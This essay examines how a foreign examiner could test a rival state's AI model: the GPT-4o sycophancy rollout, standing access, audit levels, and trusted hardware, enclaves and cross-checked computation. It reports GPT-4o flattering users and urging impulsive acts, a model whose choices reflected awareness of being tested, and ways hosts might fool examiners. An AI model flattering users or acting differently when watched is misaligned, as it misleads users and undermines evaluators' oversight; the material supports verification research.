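OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a misjudgement. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out another version, which turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

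OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

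On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The episode shows that new weights can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly and that a new system prompt can change it again within hours.

Outside examiners had probably not tested the new version. OpenAI's procedure called for external testing only of potentially frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and its account of this update names no outside examiner. A repeat test would also have finished too late, because the AI Security Institute's fastest tests take one to two weeks, including checks and a report, and the faulty version was gone in less than a week.

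E's virology questions wouldn't have caught the problem either, because they don't measure flattery. Testing more often helps only with the properties the tests cover.

Examiners have had more success testing models that companies launch under a new name. For example, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic's reviewers linked that model's choices to awareness of being tested more often than they had for three earlier models, and a shift like that can make old test results unreliable. The GPT-4o case suggests that outside testing is timed to launches and can miss changes between them.

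### Arrangements that outlast the first test

The AI Security Institute tests models after release as well as before, partly to see how they perform in ordinary use. Its most useful idea for E is to test in tiers. Quick automated tests run first, and only a worrying or surprising result leads to slower manual and expert work. E could run the automated tests on every update and send people only when the results changed. The institute says it doesn't yet know how often the automated tests miss what the manual and expert work would find.

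The White House's voluntary scheme, with its 30-day limit, is closer to a one-off test of each new model.

In Europe, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for evaluation throughout a model's life. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, and monitor the model afterwards. CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University, also describes light-touch evaluations as a commitment made by providers themselves. The triggers thus require a company to re-evaluate its own model, which is useful, but they don't give an outside examiner like E the right to test it again.

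Brundage and colleagues build time into their four assurance levels. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length | What an auditor might conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing gave no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The company's own capability tests hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | $1 million or more |
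| AAL-3, high | Several years | No hidden training run exceeds an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

A one-off visit by E would match only the first level in length, however deep its access. Brundage and colleagues write that conclusions at that level soon become outdated. They also warn that a very sceptical party would not rely on the third level when the stakes are very high, and E is such a party. They call the fourth level "treaty-grade" and suggest it might be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China. It includes inspections at short notice by several independent teams. In January 2026 they thought it might be ready by late 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

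Anthropic has given six examiners from METR internal access comparable to that of employees, according to the headline of a report by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬.

The SAFE AI Act, a proposed American law, would give resident examiners an official role. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced an outline of the bill on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline included compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

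Resident evaluators could see an update before its release and ask the engineers what had changed. They would have had the best chance of stopping the GPT-4o update, since no one outside OpenAI heard its own testers' doubts. But these evaluators would work for the company's own government, and H might accept its own officials in its developers' offices and still refuse E's.

### The case against standing access

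H's most serious objection is about leaks. A cap of five million tokens is safe enough for one test, but if it renewed every week, E could collect 260 million tokens in a year. The distillation project in Shanghai used roughly five million tokens.

H can address this by capping the yearly total and giving E only shallow access between full tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest their lowest access level might be enough for a minor update. If E checked for changes every day with 25 prompts and got ten 50-token answers to each, it would use about 4.6 million tokens a year. H could reserve fine-tuning and access to internals for updates on the agreed list.

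Standing access also uses up E's secret questions. If E wanted fresh questions for each of eight updates, it would have only 37 or 38 per test, and a model that failed them all could still have a success rate of almost 8%. An enclave would let E reuse its questions, but Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, so each test would have to be scheduled.

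Examiners who work with the same host for years may come to like its engineers, or fear that a harsh report will end their access, a pressure METR has acknowledged. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and at the third level they would forbid the audited company to pay the auditor. Other industries treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees, but this limit may be impractical for AI because there are so few leading companies.

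The Huawei centre in Banbury suggests that examiners can stay critical of a company whose products they test for years. Huawei paid for the centre's work, yet the oversight board's verdict became harsher over time. British intelligence supervised that work, and E's examiners would also answer to their own government, so E could reasonably expect them to stay critical too. As a precaution, it could replace a third of the team each year.

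Objections about staff time and delays are harder to dismiss. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer access takes up the time of the developer employees who supervise it and can interfere with release dates. The examiner also needs more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI in which developers may release a model if the agency misses its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

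By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, eight separate audits at the lowest level would still cost between $2.4 million and $4.8 million, about as much as a year of continuous work at the third level. Automation may lower both costs. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that the host appoint one person to coordinate with the examiners, which would save time on each new request.

The last objection is that an account left open for three years could be stolen at any time during that period. E can keep a standing right to test without having a permanent login. H could issue a new key for each session that expires the same evening, and limit each examiner's account to the operations that person needs. The agreement would have to set a deadline for issuing keys, such as one working day, so that H could not end E's access simply by failing to issue one.

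If H grants standing access, it should also keep old versions available. Charnock and colleagues note that examiners need continued access to superseded models to replicate earlier results. E also needs them for comparison, because a higher score might come from a change in E's testing software rather than from H's update.

### What one visit can do between states

A single visit can be useful even if its technical result holds for only a few months. H risks exposing its secrets by admitting E's examiners, and it risks more if it has something to hide, so its agreement to the visit is some evidence of good faith.

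Suppose E starts with a 30% suspicion that H is concealing a dangerous model. A host with nothing to conceal would accept a visit 80% of the time, and a host with something to conceal 40% of the time. Once H accepts, E's suspicion should fall to

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 18%,

before anyone has asked the model a question. The visit also gives both sides a tested procedure for vetting examiners, scanning drives and clearing notes. They could use it again at short notice in a crisis, when they would have no time to negotiate one.

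Suppose the examiner asks to return after a major update and the host refuses. If hosts with something to conceal refuse 60% of the time and other hosts refuse 30% of the time, the examiner's estimate of the chance that this host is concealing something rises back to 30%, where it was before the first visit.

The refusal is informative only if honest hosts refuse less often than dishonest ones. An honest H might refuse because it caught an examiner smuggling out notes, because a new government opposes all foreign inspections, or because the two states had agreed on only one visit. E can make a refusal easier to interpret by fixing the date of the second visit before the first begins and by agreeing with H on the reasons that would justify a postponement. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without adequate justification, as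 financial auditors do, and that disputes go to arbitration.

H might also offer a second visit but exclude its newest model, or allow questions but no fine-tuning. E should ask why, because a restriction that H did not need the first time may indicate what has changed.

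## Choosing hardware and premises when host and examiner are rivals

Companies and friendly governments start with some trust, and they can rely on contracts, reputation and courts when a test goes wrong. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos as too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety, according to CEPA, an American think tank. CEPA traces the institute's close partnership with the US government to Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

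If the host and examiner are rivals, no court has power over both, and each expects the other to cheat if it can do so unnoticed. They have to decide who controls each part of the setup.

| Part of the setup | What E risks if H controls it | What H risks if E controls it | A workable division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | False attestation, hidden copies of the questions | A hidden function that slips weights into the results | E supplies them, H controls what leaves |
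| Building | Tampering with the machine | Theft of the drives | H guards the outside, E guards the machine |
| Software | A program that copies the questions | A program that leaks the weights | Both read it and build it themselves |
| Attestation check | Approval of a fake enclave | Approval of a fake enclave | Each side runs its own check |
| Power and network | Power cuts at awkward moments | Signals sent out along the power line | H supplies filtered power, and there is no network |
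| Staff | Pressure on anyone who lives in H | Spying | Each side employs its own, and they watch each other |

The software and the attestation check are the easiest parts to divide between host and examiner, because both can read the same code and verify the same signed report. The power supply can leak data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, ranks radio signals and power lines as the hidden channels that can carry the most data. It recommends power-line filters and jamming.

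### When the chip maker belongs to one side

The leading enclave chips come from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all American companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* singles out untrusted suppliers as a problem for any scheme in which the United States and China check each other.

If a Chinese institute tested an American model in such an enclave, it would have to assume that the American government could not get the chip makers to sign a false report. Moving the machine to Switzerland would not help, because the same companies would still certify the chips. The American host would be much more comfortable, because the chips would come from its own country and its own guards would surround them.

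An American institute testing a Chinese model in China on the same American chips could trust the chipmakers more easily. But the host would have physical control of the machine and could attack its memory. The host would have to worry that the chips contained a function for leaking its weights.

China could use its own chips instead. Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced enclave features for AI chips. The American examiner would then face the same problem as the Chinese examiner did, because the host's side would both make and hold the chips.

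A backdoor in a chip is useful only to someone who can collect what it gathers. The machine sits in the host's building, so the host can collect the examiner's questions from it after the visit, while the examiner would have to get the weights past the host's guards. A chip from the other side is therefore less dangerous to the host than to the examiner, which is a good reason to let the examiner choose the chips.

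### The examiner's machine in the host's building

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar division, which it calls a trusted cluster. The examiner supplies, guards and operates the computers. The host controls an outer room around them, which may need a metal cage to block radio signals. The host also supervises the operators, searches them as they leave and limits how much data comes out.

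H's model fits on one large server, so E would not have to bring much hardware. H would load the weights through a one-way link, and only the 300 pass-or-fail marks would come out. The operators' screens should show nothing else, or H's supervisors would see the questions. Afterwards, both teams would watch the server being destroyed.

This is the most promising arrangement for E's visit, because E's questions stay on a machine E trusts and H's weights stay in the country. But H would have to adapt its software to chips that E chose, and Google found that even replacing the proprietary parts of a small model's code was too much work. The arrangement also cannot stop H from loading the wrong weights. The paper lists trusted clusters among the things researchers still have to build.

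### Picking a machine at random

The host may refuse to let the examiner's computers near its weights. It could then buy 20 identical servers and number them from 0 to 19. The two sides would pick one at random for the test and nine for the examiner's engineers to take apart.

Neither side should control the draw. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses a coin-flip protocol for a similar purpose. Here, each side would secretly choose a number from 0 to 19 and commit to it with a hash. They would then reveal their numbers, add them and divide by 20, and the remainder would determine the server. If H chose 13 and E chose 11, the total would be 24, so they would use server 4.

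If H had tampered with one server, it would have a 5% chance of seeing that server used in the test. If it had tampered with two, the chance that the test used one and the inspectors missed the other would be

2/20 × 10/19 ≈ 5.3%.

With five, the chance of success falls to about 1.4%, so H can't do better than roughly one in 19.

This assumes that the inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. They would strip each chip layer by layer under an electron microscope, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests saving time by working on different layers of several copies at once. It puts the price of an NVIDIA H100 at $30,000, so the 72 in nine servers would cost about $2.2 million.

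Even then, the inspectors could miss something. Researchers have built malicious circuits by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) concludes that no single technique protects well enough against tampering in design and manufacture. Choosing servers at random also doesn't help if the maker put the same undetectable backdoor in all 20.

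### Simpler and older chips

Simple chips are easier for inspectors to check. According to Cankaya's draft, nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals can both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that open-source processors exist but are far slower than leading AI hardware. H and E could use simple chips to calculate a hash or compare two results, but not to run a trillion-weight model.

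Older AI chips are a possible compromise. NVIDIA introduced the A100 in 2020, when it had little reason to hide anything in the chip to subvert tests like these, and either side could buy used A100s from sellers who didn't know what they were for. The A100 has no secure enclave, so walls and guards would have to protect both sides' secrets.

### Computing everything twice

Cankaya's draft recommends that researchers largely stop looking for a complex chip that both rivals trust. Each side would instead rely on its own hardware, and a result would count only if the two sides' machines agreed.

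Different chips round numbers differently, so a cheat could blame a mismatch on rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, removes much of that excuse. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when they used the same type of chip, the same software and the same number of requests processed together. The only exceptions were some models with heavily compressed weights, where Cankaya traced the mismatches to particular pieces of code.

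Cankaya also wrote an emulator that imitates several generations of NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. In tests, it predicted every bit of the chips' results. Most tests covered single blocks of a four-billion-weight model, but one covered a full pass through all 36 layers.

This prototype could let a Chinese examiner check an American chip's arithmetic on a Chinese processor. Emulating the whole virology test would probably take far too long, but E could check a random sample. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would give a 96% chance of catching a machine that falsified one result in a thousand. The checking processor needs the weights, so it would have to stay in H's building.

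Duplicate computation can also protect H. If a machine hid weights in its answers, a second machine running the same model would produce different answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that rounding differences could still hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. Over 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each, that is less than four kilobytes of H's terabyte of weights.

However, checking the arithmetic does not keep the questions secret, and if H wanted to repeat the test on a second machine, it would need the questions for that too. The two sides could agree to repeat only the harmless questions, but then H could not check the virology results.

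Cankaya and colleagues also propose a gateway for a whole data centre, which could help E check what H runs after the visit. It would hash all traffic entering and leaving the data centre and send E only the hashes. E could later pick some hashes at random and have H feed the original data into a secure checking facility. A passive splitter, an optical device with no processor, would give H a copy of everything E received, so H could confirm that no secrets were leaving.

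Nobody has built the hardware yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for a few months. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) adds that such monitoring works only if it intercepts all or almost all communication, which is much harder in a data centre than around one disconnected server.

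### Sealed chips that both sides helped to design

Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which are chips sealed in tamper-resistant enclosures. Each enclosure would also contain a second processor, the guarantee processor, and all data going in or out would pass through it. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that, for example, the model with a certain hash got 212 of 300 questions right, and reveal nothing else. Some attacks on today's enclaves involve attaching a device to the chip's memory. The flexHEG enclosure would cover the memory too, so nobody could do this without breaking the seal.

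Both sides could read the open-source design, but they would also have to watch the factories. Petrie and colleagues accept that the first devices would come from factories without international oversight, and suggest that experts from both sides review each design decision and take sample devices apart.

Development has probably fallen behind the early plans. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) expected compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In June 2025 the project's technical volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), still listed the secure enclosure and a trustworthy guarantee processor as future work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an April survey, finds a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access.

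H and E would not need the full system, which could extend to most of the world's large data centres. Petrie and colleagues point out that even a few prototypes would allow internationally verifiable tests of models, and one server would be enough to test H's model.

### A site in a third country

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing either side's data. They discuss a neutral site as one option. They think states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after a few years of serious effort.

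*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious, because any company in the supply chain, such as NVIDIA, Intel, the chip manufacturer TSMC or the memory maker Micron, could have introduced a weakness. Satisfying both sides might take years of collaboration.

A neutral site would protect E's questions better than a machine in H's possession, but H would have to send its weights abroad and rely on guards it doesn't employ. The third country might also favour one side, or have spies from one side in its security service. For a single test, E's own server in H's building seems the better choice. A neutral site makes more sense if many states share it and use it for years.

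### Whether a visit is worth the risk

Better hardware doesn't stop E's examiners from learning how H builds its models. Petrie and colleagues warn that extensive transparency could speed up the transfer of technology between rivals and make their race worse.

H could also show E a harmless model in place of the real one. Trustworthy hardware could make this deception more convincing by giving E a genuine certificate for the harmless model.

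A visit that goes badly might leave the two states more suspicious of each other. Suppose H cheats in 5% of visits, and E's checks catch half of the cheating but also raise a false alarm in 10% of honest visits. Out of 1,000 visits, E would get 25 true alarms and 95 false ones. Almost four in five alarms would be false, but E's government might treat any of them as proof of cheating.

Cankaya warns in a draft that an agreement would quickly collapse if states treated every technical fault as a violation. Cankaya recommends testing the equipment for typical false alarms beforehand and agreeing on disclosure and investigation steps that can distinguish a fault from a deliberate act. Such political questions get less attention than the engineering. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty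 problems.

The best reply to the sceptics is that H wants to cheat without getting caught, so the checks don't have to be perfect. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

If H would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. Inspectors would have a 45% chance of discovering tampering with one of the 20 servers, provided they could recognise it. H might also want to test E's models in return. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes agreements in which the main penalty is that the other states also stop complying and allowing checks. This reasoning is weakest in the case E fears most, where a decisive military advantage might be worth more to H than any penalty.

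A visit can also be useful to E even if E doesn't trust the hardware much. A correct and dangerous answer is convincing no matter which chip produced it, and even if the score is low, H has committed to a statement about one file. If E later found that H was using a different file, E could show other governments the mismatch.

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that he could imagine sharing safety warnings even with China if a model could help someone build a biological weapon. H and E could design a test to produce only that kind of warning. The warning would reveal little about how H built its model, and both states would have reason to act on it, since terrorists could use such a weapon against either of them.
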